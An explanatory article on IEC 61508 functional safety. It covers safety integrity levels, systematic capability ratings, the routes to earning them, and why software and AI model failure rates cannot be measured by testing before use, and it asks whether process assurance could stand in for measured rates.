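# Systematic capability in IEC 61508, and whether assurance of AI developers' processes can replace measured failure rates

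## What is a safety integrity level, and which failures can it count?

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade, from SIL 1 to SIL 4 (the strictest), for how reliably an automatic protective function has to work. The grades come from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems built from electrical, electronic and programmable parts. It is used for emergency shutdown in chemical plants, railway signalling, machine guards and the dose controls of radiotherapy machines, among other systems. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition in 1998, and committees have since derived narrower standards from it for process plants, cars, railways and other sectors.

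*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) traces the need for such a standard to the 1980s, when programmable controllers became available for safety logic that electromechanical relays had previously handled. Engineers found relay circuits easy to understand and check. A software fault, however, could go unnoticed for years until a particular operating condition triggered it, and the profession had no agreed way of developing software for safety work. The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, was still current in mid-2026. National committees received a draft of its successor, the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), for a vote in February 2025.

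The standard covers only functional safety, which the IEC (2004) defines as the part of safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. A sensor that cuts the power to an overheating motor provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't respond to inputs.

### A tank that overpressures once a year

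Lundteigen's worked example is a tank that separates gas from liquid. About once a year a control valve on the outlet closes when it should not, and pressure builds up. Left alone, the tank could explode. Suppose the plant can tolerate that outcome once in 1,000 years. The protection then has to make the accident 1,000 times rarer than the event that starts it:

required risk reduction = (1 per year) ÷ (1/1,000 per year) = 1,000

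Two devices share the work. An electronic trip measures the pressure and, when it climbs too high, shuts the valve through which the tank fills. A mechanical relief valve opens under pressure and lets gas out. Lundteigen assigns a factor of 100 to the trip and a factor of 10 to the relief valve. A factor of 100 means that the trip may fail on at most one in every 100 occasions when the plant needs it. This chance, that a safety function does not work when called on, is its probability of failure on demand, and it is simply the reciprocal of the risk reduction factor. The yearly frequency of an accident is then

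1 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

The multiplication is valid only if the trip and the relief valve fail independently. If a single cause can disable both, accidents will happen more often than calculated.

A safety function is an action that a system must take, or a state that it must keep, to prevent a particular hazard from causing harm. The trip's safety function is to close the inlet valve when the pressure passes a set limit. The pressure sensor, the controller, its software and the valve are elements, the parts of a safety system that each perform some of the function. A specification has to state what the function does and how dependably it must do it. In an example from the IEC, a machine has a rotating blade under a hinged cover. If anyone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second, at SIL 2.

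An engineer finds the grade for the tank's trip by looking up 1/100 in the standard's table of bands. The version here adds a right-hand column with the equivalent risk reduction.

| Level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction factor (per-demand functions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
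| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 |

The trip's figure, 10⁻², lies on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Strictly, it belongs to SIL 1, since each band excludes its upper end, but Lundteigen takes the more conservative option and sets a SIL 2 target. The relief valve gets no SIL, because the standard does not cover purely mechanical equipment, but it still affects the trip's target. Without the valve, the trip would have to provide the whole factor of 1,000, and the same cautious reading of the table would raise its target to SIL 3. A SIL is a requirement on one function against one hazard, given the other protection in place.

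The per-demand column suits functions that, like the trip, act only when something goes wrong. For functions that work continuously or face frequent demands, the useful measure is the number of dangerous failures per hour of operation. Carrone (2016), in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, gives the standard's limit for "low demand" as no more than one demand a year, so the tank just qualifies. The two scales differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year. A function that faces one demand a year and fails on one demand in 100 will fail dangerously about once in a century, or once in a million hours. Both that hourly rate, 10⁻⁶, and one failure in 100 demands mark the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

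There is no SIL 0, and IEC 61508 does not apply where a system needs less than SIL 1. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains that, at the top of the scale, the standard lets nobody claim better than one failure in 100,000 demands or in a billion hours of operation (about 114,000 years). Taken literally, the table would instead require a SIL 4 function to fail at least once in 100,000 demands. Some industries refuse to use SIL 4 because they think it unrealistic, according to Lundteigen, while railway signalling depends on it.

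### Worn valves and wrong code

To find out whether a design meets the trip's target, an engineer has to estimate how often the trip will fail. The cause of the failure matters a great deal to that estimate.

The inlet valve's spring weakens and its seat corrodes, until one day the valve sticks open. IEC 61508 calls this a random hardware failure, meaning one that happens at a random time because the hardware has degraded. Nobody can tell when a given valve will stick, but across thousands of similar valves in similar service, the number that stick each year may be fairly steady. *Random Failure*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, makes the same distinction between a single event, which is unpredictable, and its rate, which may be predictable. Companies therefore pool their maintenance records. Norway's oil and gas industry set up one such database, OREDA, in 1981,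 according to Operations Engineer's *safety all the way through*.

A rate from such records leads to a probability in a few steps. Call the rate of dangerous, unnoticed failures λ, and suppose that staff test the valve every τ hours. Just after a successful test the chance that the valve has failed is close to zero. It then grows in proportion to time, reaching about λτ just before the next test, so that its average over the interval is about λτ/2. For illustration, let λ be one failure in a million hours and let the staff test once a year:

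10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0044

The engineer repeats the exercise for the sensor and the controller's hardware. The trip needs all three parts to work, so the engineer adds the three small probabilities of failure. If the sensor contributes 0.002 and the controller 0.001, the total is about 0.0074, inside the SIL 2 band. Testing twice a year would halve the total because staff would find failed parts sooner. The equipment itself would be no more reliable, as Lundteigen points out about shorter test intervals in general.

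All this assumes that the valves in the records resemble the valve on the tank. How much operating experience is enough is a matter of judgement. Lundteigen cites a suggestion from exida, a certification company, of 30 million operating hours spread over at least ten applications. It would take 1,000 devices 3.4 years to accumulate those hours, and a change to the hardware or software during that time can invalidate the data.

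Now suppose that the programmer of the controller entered the pressure limit in the wrong unit, so that the trip is set to a pressure the tank can't survive. Although nothing has worn out, the trip will fail on its first demand and on every later one, in every plant that runs the same program, until somebody corrects it. This is a systematic failure, which the standard defines as one that follows deterministically from a cause and that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation can remove. Morgan (2018) discusses this definition in *Systematic and random error in systems*. Morgan finds the standard's wording puzzling and thinks its definition of random hardware failure is incomplete, because stray photons can flip a memory bit at random without any obvious degradation.

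Hardware can also fail systematically. If a designer chooses an actuator too weak to close the inlet valve under real operating conditions, every valve of that design will fail when those conditions arise. The same valve could also fail randomly, through corrosion, but years of corrosion data would not help predict failures caused by the undersized actuator.

The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost on 4 June 1996. Carrone describes how it carried two identical units for measuring its attitude and movement, one active and one on standby. Their software came from Ariane 4, which had different requirements. In flight, the software tried to convert a 64-bit number that was too large to fit into 16 bits, and the active unit shut down. The flight computer could not switch to the standby unit, which had shut down for the same reason one 72-millisecond cycle earlier. About 39 seconds after the start of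 the flight sequence, the rocket veered off course and broke up.

A duplicate protects well against wear. If each unit had a one in 1,000 chance of breaking down on a flight, independently of the other, the chance of losing both would be one in a million. But the second unit gave no protection against a fault in the shared software, because both units ran the same code on the same kind of input.

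Probability can apply to software failures, as *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues. A program that fails on a certain input will always fail on it, but the inputs may arrive at random. If one demand in 500 produces a reading that the trip's software mishandles, the software has a probability of failure on demand of 1/500. That number depends on the operational profile, which is the mix and frequency of inputs and conditions that a system meets in real use. Ariane's conversion routine had a different profile on its new rocket, and a fault that had always been in the routine led to the loss of the rocket.

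A wrong line of code has some probability of causing a failure, but an engineer has no good way to obtain it in advance. To calculate it, the engineer would have to know which inputs cause failure, and anyone who knew that would fix the code. Failure records from other programs are a poor substitute because those programs contain different mistakes. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) adds two reasons from earlier work by Littlewood and Strigini. Software often goes into new kinds of system, where past experience does not transfer well, and its behaviour is discontinuous. For example, a signed 16-bit integer can hold 32,767 but not 32,768, so success just below a limit is no evidence of what happens just above it. Testing can measure failure rates directly, but for very low rates it would take far longer than any project lasts.

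### One target, two treatments

IEC 61508 responds by splitting the problem. Written as a sum, the chance that the trip fails when needed is roughly

P(failure) ≈ P(random hardware failure) + P(systematic failure)

Engineers calculate the random term from failure rates and check it against the SIL band, but they do not calculate the systematic term. Burwood, quoted in Operations Engineer, gives the practitioner's view: "You don't quantify the performance of code." The standard instead prescribes methods of specification, design, checking and management, which become more rigorous as the SIL rises. The aim, according to Lundteigen, is to make the contribution of systematic faults negligible for the given SIL.

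exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures* reports the reasoning behind the split. The standards committee thought of a systematic failure as something that a change in a design or procedure could permanently fix. Once fixed, it would not recur, so there was no point in counting it towards a failure rate. The argument assumes that the fix always works completely. It also deals only with faults that have already come to light, whereas the accident that worries a plant's owner may come from one that has not.

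A SIL therefore specifies both a band of failure probabilities and a degree of engineering rigour. If a supplier shows that the trip's hardware has a probability of failure on demand of 0.0074, that figure doesn't account for the wrongly entered pressure limit. Confidence that such errors have been avoided comes from a separate rating, systematic capability, which limits the SIL that can be claimed for the function, however good its hardware figures are.

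### Process evidence and product evidence

Two kinds of evidence could persuade an assessor that the trip's software is sound. Process evidence concerns how its makers worked, including the methods they followed, who reviewed the specification, whether the reviewers were independent, how competent the staff were, and what records they kept. A record that two engineers checked the pressure limit is one example. Product evidence concerns the finished trip. It includes test results, such as the trip closing the valve at the right pressure, as well as analysis of the code, mathematical proofs about it, and its operating history.

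Process evidence and product evidence are connected, because a process generates most of the product evidence. Habli and colleagues grant that a rigorous process gives grounds for trusting its outputs, such as test results, and a test result is worth little if nobody knows which version of the software the testers ran. But they object to inferring from a well-run process that a safety function meets its required failure rate. A failure rate describes chance in the world, in this case how often the trip will fail, while process evidence changes an assessor's confidence, which is a matter of limited knowledge. They see a large gap between the two that needs an explicit argument about the product itself, and they note that DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software, expressly assigns no failure rates to its levels of rigour.

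One view is that a poor process should limit what a developer may claim. For example, if nobody reviewed the specification, nobody should rely on the trip to reduce risk by a factor of 100. A much stronger view is that a good process shows the failure rate to be low. Accepting the first view does not require accepting the second.

The same choice now arises for artificial intelligence. A trained model does not wear out, and under IEC 61508 its failures would count as systematic, like those of any other software. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of an international technical report on AI and functional safety, warns that it is hard to explain why machine-learned functions behave as they do or to guarantee their performance, and that a model will be wrong if its training data leave out important cases. For the gravest failures, such as a model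 giving real help to someone building a weapon, even a very low rate would matter, and nobody can observe such a rate before release. Outsiders can already inspect the developer's test records, its reviews and the independence of the people who approve a release. It is still a question whether such findings could limit what a developer may claim for a model, and a harder one whether they could ever replace a measured failure rate.

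## How is systematic capability earned, and how does it cap the integrity level?

The wrongly entered pressure limit and the undersized actuator in the tank example would not appear in any table of failure rates. Systematic capability (SC) rates how confident an assessor can be that an element is free enough of such systematic faults. It runs from SC 1 to SC 4, and each grade matches the SIL of the same number. The second edition of IEC 61508 introduced the term in 2010, after users of the first edition had applied its requirements on systematic faults in different ways. Before that, engineers sometimes spoke of a "claim limit". Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?*, which reproduces guidance that the IEC published in 2005, explains this as the highest SIL that anyone can claim for a safety function that uses the part.

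### One element, one function

Clause 3.5.9 of IEC 61508-4 defines systematic capability, and each phrase of the definition narrows what the rating covers. *Systematic Capability for Elements* (Reeve, 2014) explains the definition using the example of a temperature transmitter rated SC 2.

The rating is a measure of how much confidence the evidence supports, not of how often the element will fail. Peter Ladkin calls it "a non-numerical quality" in an email from a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, quoted in *What do we know about software reliability?* (Morgan, 2020). The "2" in SC 2 refers to the requirements for SIL 2. Those requirements include a band of failure probabilities, but nobody has measured whether failures from the transmitter's design faults fall within it.

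The confidence applies to one element, here the transmitter, performing one stated function. Reeve's transmitter measures temperatures from 0 to 100 °C, to within 2 °C, and reports them as a current of 4 to 20 milliamps. If a plant uses it to measure 150 °C, the rating doesn't apply.

Finally, the rating holds only if the user installs, operates and maintains the element according to its safety manual, which the supplier must provide. Reeve also shows a specimen data sheet for an SC 2 position sensor. It restricts the sensor to temperatures from −20 to 70 °C and a life of ten years, and carries a warning that the digital communications have not been assessed for safety use. A plant that reads the position over the digital link instead of from the current signal therefore cannot rely on the SC 2 rating.

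Systematic capability is a rating of a product, not of its manufacturer. When exida certifies a product, its assessors examine the supplier's quality and safety management as well as the design, but the same company can sell one controller with SC 3 and another with no rating. Omron stresses that a component also has no SIL of its own. A "SIL 2 valve" is shorthand for a valve that can support functions up to SIL 2, and the buyer still needs other information, such as its failure rates, to show that a particular function reaches that level.

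### Three routes to a rating

Part 2 of the standard offers three ways to earn the rating, called Routes 1S, 2S and 3S.

Route 1S means developing the element under a controlled lifecycle, using techniques that the standard prescribes. The lifecycle runs from specification through design and integration to validation, which checks that the finished product meets its safety requirements. For each phase, Reeve recommends a plan that states who checks the output, when and how they check it, and what counts as a pass. For the tank's trip, a competent engineer might compare the pressure limit in the program with the one in the specification before anyone connects the controller to the valve. A completed review form, an email or a test report can serve as evidence.

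The prescribed techniques have two purposes, which exida calls fault avoidance and fault control. Checking the units in the specification is fault avoidance, because it keeps a mistake out of the product. Fault control limits the effects of mistakes that get through. For example, a separate timer can monitor the controller's program and close the inlet valve if the program gets stuck. The requirements are cumulative, so a product with SC 2 has also met every requirement for SC 1.

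Under Route 2S, "proven in use", a supplier who never followed the prescribed lifecycle can argue that the element has worked for long enough, in similar enough conditions, that a serious systematic fault is unlikely to remain. At the higher levels, this requires a very large amount of failure-free operation. It also requires records that correctly identify systematic failures, which is hard. For example, a software fault might freeze the output of a pressure transmitter. A technician disconnects a wire to insert a current meter, which cuts the power and restarts the transmitter's processor. The reading is now correct, so the technician logs a loose connection, and the systematic failure is never recorded.

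Changing the transmitter's software can also invalidate the old experience. So can moving it to a hotter or electrically noisier plant, where conditions may trigger faults that the old ones never did.

Route 3S is for existing software, such as a commercial operating system, whose developers did not follow the standard. The supplier has to assemble the evidence afterwards, including what the software is meant to do, how it is designed, and how it has been tested.

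All three routes lead to the same scale, so an SC 2 on a data sheet may rest mainly on process evidence (Route 1S) or on operating history, which is product evidence (Route 2S). Reeve advises buyers to check which route the supplier used.

### How the technique tables work

For Route 1S, the standard lists techniques in tables, with a column for each SIL. A developer earns SC 3 by following the SIL 3 column throughout. If a controller's hardware meets the SIL 3 column but its software meets only the SIL 2 column, the controller gets SC 2.

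These rows come from a table on validation that Reeve reproduces from Part 2:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project management | M, low | M, low | M, medium | M, high |
| Functional testing | HR, high | HR, high | HR, high | HR, high |
| Expanded functional testing | –, low | HR, low | HR, medium | HR, high |
| Statistical testing | –, low | –, low | R, medium | R, high |
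| Static analysis and failure analysis | R, low | R, low | NR | NR |
| Field experience | R, low | R, low | R, medium | NR |

M means mandatory. HR means highly recommended, and Lundteigen explains that a developer who leaves out such a technique must give a reason. R means recommended, and the developer may choose a comparable technique without giving a reason. A dash means the standard makes no recommendation either way. NR means not recommended, and a developer who uses the technique should justify it.

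The second word in each cell is the minimum effectiveness, meaning how thoroughly the developer must apply the technique. For project management, low effectiveness means defining who does what, scheduling the work and training the staff. High effectiveness adds, among other things, validation by people independent of the designers, formal version control and failure statistics. For expanded functional testing, low effectiveness means checking that the safety functions still work when a faulty process holds the inputs in an abnormal state. At high effectiveness, the testers also try unusual changes in the inputs, including very rare ones.

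A higher SIL can also rule out a technique. Field experience is acceptable support for validation up to SIL 3, but the table recommends against it at SIL 4. At SIL 1 and SIL 2, static analysis (examining a design without running it) is acceptable when combined only with failure analysis. From SIL 3, the table instead recommends combinations that include dynamic analysis, which requires running the system.

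Statistical testing is the technique in the table that comes closest to measuring a failure rate, because the testers choose inputs to match the operational profile. The table lists it only as recommended, and only from SIL 3 upwards. A developer can earn SC 4 without it by using a comparable technique.

Part 3 applies the same approach to software, and the IEC (2010) describes its techniques as "graded against the required systematic capability". An annex adds an informal scale of rigour. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for developers and assessors, quotes the scale:

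| Rigour | What it requires | Example | Suggested minimum for |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Few or no objective criteria for acceptance | Testing based on judgement, field trials | SIL 1 and SIL 2 |
| R2 | Objective criteria that can give high confidence | Tests that measure how much of the code they cover | SIL 3, where available |
| R3 | Systematic reasoning that the software has the required property | Formal proof | SIL 4, or the highest rigour available |

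The suggestion for SIL 2 is surprisingly weak. A SIL 2 function must work on at least 99 of every 100 demands, but a developer could meet the suggested minimum for its software with tests that have no objective pass mark. The scale is only advice, and the annex warns against applying it simplistically. The IEC's draft of the third edition still contains an annex of this kind.

The tables do not convert a set of techniques into a probability. Omron's *Is It Necessary To Choose Techniques And Measures From Those Recommended*, a page of guidance on the first edition, warns that the software tables "are not checklists" that can guarantee integrity, and that no algorithm for combining the techniques can ensure success. The right choice depends on factors such as the developers' experience with a technique and the size of the application. Developers may use techniques outside the tables, and should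 agree with the assessor on the reasons for departing from a strong recommendation.

Ladkin thinks assessments still tend towards box-ticking. He accepts the general idea behind the tables: he would rely more on code from a team that had thoroughly used SPARK, a programming language designed for mathematical checking, than on code from an arbitrary, unsupervised contractor. But he objects that the standard covers whether a developer used formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software) and not how, why or for what. Even whether a developer used them can be hard to establish. For example, engineers disagree about whether it counts as a formal method to draw a design in UML, a diagram notation that does not always have one precise meaning, and use a commercial tool to turn the diagrams into code. Morgan, replying to Ladkin, describes companies where people tick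 the boxes without asking whether the practices suit the purpose.

This criticism is fair because the same tick can stand for very different work. One team may prove that the trip closes the valve at every pressure above the limit, while another proves some minor property of its display. Effectiveness levels and the scale of rigour reduce the problem, but someone still has to judge whether the team proved the right property.

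### Who makes the judgement

The standard calls for a functional safety assessment, in which someone independent examines the evidence. The required independence rises with the SIL. The 61508 Association reproduces the table:

- At SIL 1, the minimum is an independent person, who has no direct responsibility for the work under assessment.
- At SIL 2, it is an independent person or an independent department, depending on factors such as the novelty and complexity of the design.
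- At SIL 3, it is an independent department or an independent organisation, depending on the same factors.
- At SIL 4, it is an independent organisation, with separate management and resources.

These are strong recommendations, and a company that does not follow them should record its reasons. A large manufacturer may use an internal group as the independent organisation, even at SIL 4, if the group has the necessary skills and is separate enough from the developers.

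The guide breaks the software requirements into targets. For each one, it states the objective, suggests ways to meet it at different SILs, and lists the evidence for the assessor to check. An assessor can accept an unlisted technique if it meets the spirit of the standard and suits the SIL. The association considers its guide usable at SIL 3 only under certain conditions, such as independent oversight of the certifier, and says the guide needs further work before it is used at SIL 4.

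The IEC does not certify anything itself. Independent certification bodies do that, and accreditation bodies check the certifiers. Buyers may then rely on the certificate without examining the manufacturer's work themselves. An American nuclear plant that wants to use ordinary commercial equipment for safety has to establish that the equipment is dependable, and one way is to survey how the supplier controls quality. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2021), an industry association, proposed a method based on accreditation and certification. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American regulator, said in a presentation that the method was meant to let buyers rely on SIL certification in place of their own survey (NRC, 2021). A plant that uses the method relies on the certifier's assessment of the manufacturer and the accreditor's assessment of the certifier. The regulator later endorsed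 the method, with clarifications, in NRC's *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Digital Instrumentation and Control Items*.

### Three tests for one claim

A claim that a function meets a given SIL has to pass three tests. The systematic capability has to be high enough, the calculated probability of failure has to be low enough, and the hardware has to satisfy the architectural constraints, which are rules about how much backup a design needs. The lowest result decides:

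SIL that can be claimed = lowest of (limit from SC, limit from architecture, band of calculated probability)

The architectural constraints depend partly on hardware fault tolerance, which is the number of dangerous faults a group of elements can have and still do its job. A single sensor has a tolerance of 0, and a pair in which either sensor can trigger the trip has a tolerance of 1. The constraints also depend on how well engineers understand the ways a device fails, and on the share of its failures that are safe or quickly detected. Lundteigen compares the constraints to brake pads because they limit how much anyone can gain by using optimistic failure rates in a calculation.

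The tests can give different SIL limits, as they do for the position sensor on Reeve's specimen data sheet. The sensor's systematic capability is SC 2, and its calculated probability of failure on demand, 0.0094, lies in the SIL 2 band. But it is a complex device, and only 74% of its failures are safe or detected. In Lundteigen's architecture table, such a device can support only SIL 1 when used alone. A second sensor would raise the architectural limit to SIL 2. The total probability of failure on demand for a SIL 2 function must also stay below 0.01, so one such sensor would use up 94% of the allowance and leave only 6% for the controller and the valve.

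Reeve suggests checking architecture first, then systematic capability, and calculating the probability last. This order saves work because the designer may have to add elements to pass the first two checks, which would change the calculation.

Now suppose that the tank has no relief valve, so that the trip needs to reach SIL 3. The owner buys better equipment, and the architecture is adequate for SIL 3. The trip has one sensor, one controller and one valve, and it needs all of them to work:

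| Element | Systematic capability | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | SC 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Controller | SC 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Valve | SC 2 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Whole trip | SC 2 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The total of 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ is one failure in about 1,500 demands, which is within the SIL 3 band of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. But a design fault in either the sensor or the valve would be enough to disable the trip, and both have only SC 2, so the owner can claim no more than SIL 2.

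To claim more than SIL 2, the owner could replace both the sensor and the valve with SC 3 versions, or add more elements. Replacing only the sensor would not be enough, because the valve would still have SC 2. Better hardware data would not help either. If the valve's probability of failure fell to a tenth of its present value, the total would fall to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, but the claim would still stop at SIL 2.

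### When two elements can claim more than one

In the trip above, the lowest-rated component sets the limit for the whole function because each element is a single point of failure. This is not true in general, though people often summarise the rule this way, and exida tells readers that an SC 2 product cannot be part of a SIL 3 function.

Clause 7.4.3 of Part 2 makes an exception for redundant elements. If a systematic fault in one element can disable the function only in combination with a systematic fault in another, and the elements are sufficiently independent, the designer may claim one level more than the lowest SC among them. Two such SC 2 sensors can together count as SC 3.

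The designer can take this extra level only once, however many elements there are. In Reeve's example, three SC 2 elements together reach SC 3 and no higher. Microchip, a chip manufacturer, explains that a designer also can't build up the rating in stages. Two SC 1 elements can make an SC 2 pair, but two such pairs do not make an SC 3 group. Mixed ratings may bring no benefit, since combining an SC 1 element with an SC 2 element gives SC 2, which the better element already had.

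The extra level is a smaller gain than probability theory would allow. If each element failed on one demand in 100, adding a fully independent second element would make the function fail 100 times less often, but one SIL corresponds to a factor of only ten. Giving partial credit for redundancy makes sense when nobody can show that the two designs share no mistakes.

To claim the extra level, the designer must analyse what could make both elements fail together, and show that it is unlikely enough for the SIL in question. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, quotes the approaches that the standard suggests:

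- The elements can use different methods to achieve the same result.
- They can use different types of equipment.
- They can avoid shared parts and services, such as a power supply, whose failure would be dangerous.
- They can have separate procedures for operation, maintenance and testing.

The last of these is easy to overlook. If the same technician calibrates two different pressure sensors against the same faulty gauge, both will read low.

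Using two identical sensors normally doesn't raise the systematic capability level, because both contain the same design faults, as the two identical units on Ariane 5 did. The second sensor does help against wear, so it lowers the calculated probability of failure and increases the hardware fault tolerance. Kenexis doubts that even using different devices makes systematic failures unlikely, and researchers have tested whether separately developed designs fail independently.

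The owner of the tank can now rework the trip. Either of two sensors will trigger it, and two valves sit one after the other on the inlet pipe, so that closing either one stops the flow. The controller stays as it was. To estimate the hardware figures, assume that one in ten of the failures in each pair affects both members. The chance of two separate failures at the same time is small enough to ignore. The sensors then contribute about 2 × 10⁻⁵ and the valves about 4 × 10⁻⁵:

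2 × 10⁻⁵ + 5 × 10⁻⁵ + 4 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴

| Design | Probability of failure on demand | Lowest SC in the chain | Highest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, one valve | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | SC 2 | SIL 2 |
| Two different sensors, one valve | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ | SC 2 (valve) | SIL 2 |
| Two identical sensors, two identical valves | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | SC 2 (both pairs) | SIL 2 |
| Two different sensors, two different valves | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | SC 3 | SIL 3 |

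For simplicity, the table uses the same share of joint failures for identical and different devices. The last two designs therefore have the same calculated probability of failure, but only the one with different devices can support a SIL 3 claim, assuming the devices in each pair are sufficiently independent of each other. The lowest rating in the chain from sensor to controller to valve still sets the limit, but each pair in that design now counts as SC 3.

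### A veto or a substitute

An engineer has a failure rate for the valve based on data from similar valves, and the SC rating can lower but not raise the SIL the engineer may claim from it. A valve with SC 4 and a probability of failure of 5 × 10⁻³ supports SIL 2 at best. This use of the rating requires only the weaker view of process evidence, that poor work should limit a claim.

The figure of 5 × 10⁻⁵ describes the controller's circuits, and the calculation has no term for the controller's software. If the owner claims SIL 3 for the whole trip, the claim implies that software failures are also rare enough for SIL 3. Only the SC 3 rating supports that part of the claim, so in practice the rating substitutes for a measured failure rate.

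The standard does not state that SC 3 software fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. Ladkin says probabilities were deliberately left out of its treatment of systematic failure, and that systematic capability "finessed" the problem. Morgan prefers the word "fudged", and argues that nobody can speak meaningfully of software reliability without a rigorous model of the inputs the software will receive and of what its outputs will act on.

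Some practitioners give the rating less weight. Kenexis points out that IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, mentions systematic capability only in its definitions and favours a qualitative approach to systematic failures. The firm warns plant owners not to let a supplier's SC replace their own checks and engineering judgement, because owners can introduce new systematic faults when they build the device into a larger system. This advice is sensible, but it still leaves a qualitative judgement that the software is good enough for SIL 3 in place of a failure rate.

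The size of the gap is easy to see in the reworked trip. Suppose that its program mishandles one demand in 500, and that the assessor, after an honest and careful review, has given the controller SC 3. The hardware calculation predicts one failure in about 9,000 demands. With the software fault included, the probability of failure is roughly

1/500 + 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 0.0021

or one failure in about 470 demands. At one demand a year, the tank would explode about once in 470 years, more than twice as often as the plant can tolerate. The trip would still pass all three tests for SIL 3, because the 1/500 does not appear in any of them.

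## Why can the failure rate of critical software or an AI model not be measured before use?

The reworked trip passed all three tests for SIL 3 even though its program mishandled one demand in 500. Realistic testing would probably have exposed the fault. Testers could connect the controller to a simulator, feed it pressure readings like those from the real tank, and count the failures. A program that mishandles one demand in 500 would get through 1,500 demands without a failure with probability (499/500)¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. Testers who saw no failures would therefore have good reason to think that the program fails less than once in 500 demands.

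### How many successes are enough

Suppose that a program fails on each demand with probability p, regardless of what happened on earlier demands. It survives n demands with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want this to equal some small number α, because α is the chance that a program as bad as p slips through:

(1 − p)ⁿ = α

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(1/α) ÷ −ln(1 − p). When p is small, −ln(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so

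n ≈ ln(1/α) ÷ p

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3, so the testers need about 3/p demands without a failure. For 99% confidence, they need about 4.6/p. "95% confidence" means that a program with a failure probability of p or higher would pass this test at most one time in 20.

SIL 3 requires the trip to fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. To support that figure for its software with 95% confidence, testers need 3,000 demands without a failure. The real tank would take 3,000 years to produce them, but a simulator that runs one demand a minute would take 50 hours. The faulty program would have about one chance in 400 of passing this test.

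Annex D of Part 7 of IEC 61508 applies this rule to existing software with an operating history. The annex is guidance, and nobody has to follow it. It asks for the following amounts of failure-free operation:

| Level | Demands, 95% confidence | Demands, 99% confidence | Hours, 95% confidence | Hours, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |
| SIL 3 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 300 million | 460 million |
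| SIL 2 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 30 million | 46 million |
| SIL 1 | 300 | 460 | 3 million | 4.6 million |

In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) reproduce the annex with 4.6 × 10⁵ hours in the last cell. The formula gives 4.6 × 10⁶. The smaller number cannot be right, because 99% confidence would then require fewer hours than 95%.

The annex sets p at the strict end of each band, which is 10⁻⁴ for SIL 3. Showing only that the software falls within the band takes a tenth as much evidence. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) lists these smaller figures.

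For functions that act on demand, the amount of testing needed can be manageable. The main software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, because the plant had other protection as well. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) reports that statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. Testing is much less practical for functions that work continuously, since the three billion hours in the table is more than 340,000 years.

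### A million years of testing

Civil aviation requires some systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that makes this requirement look reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

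Also in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test for such rates. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. This is ten times stricter than one failure in a billion hours. The expected wait for a single failure is 1,141,550 years with one copy on test, 114,155 years with ten copies, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

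Fixing faults as testing finds them does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli took data from an earlier experiment in which programmers had removed faults from a program one at a time. The program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures early, and the remaining faults rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

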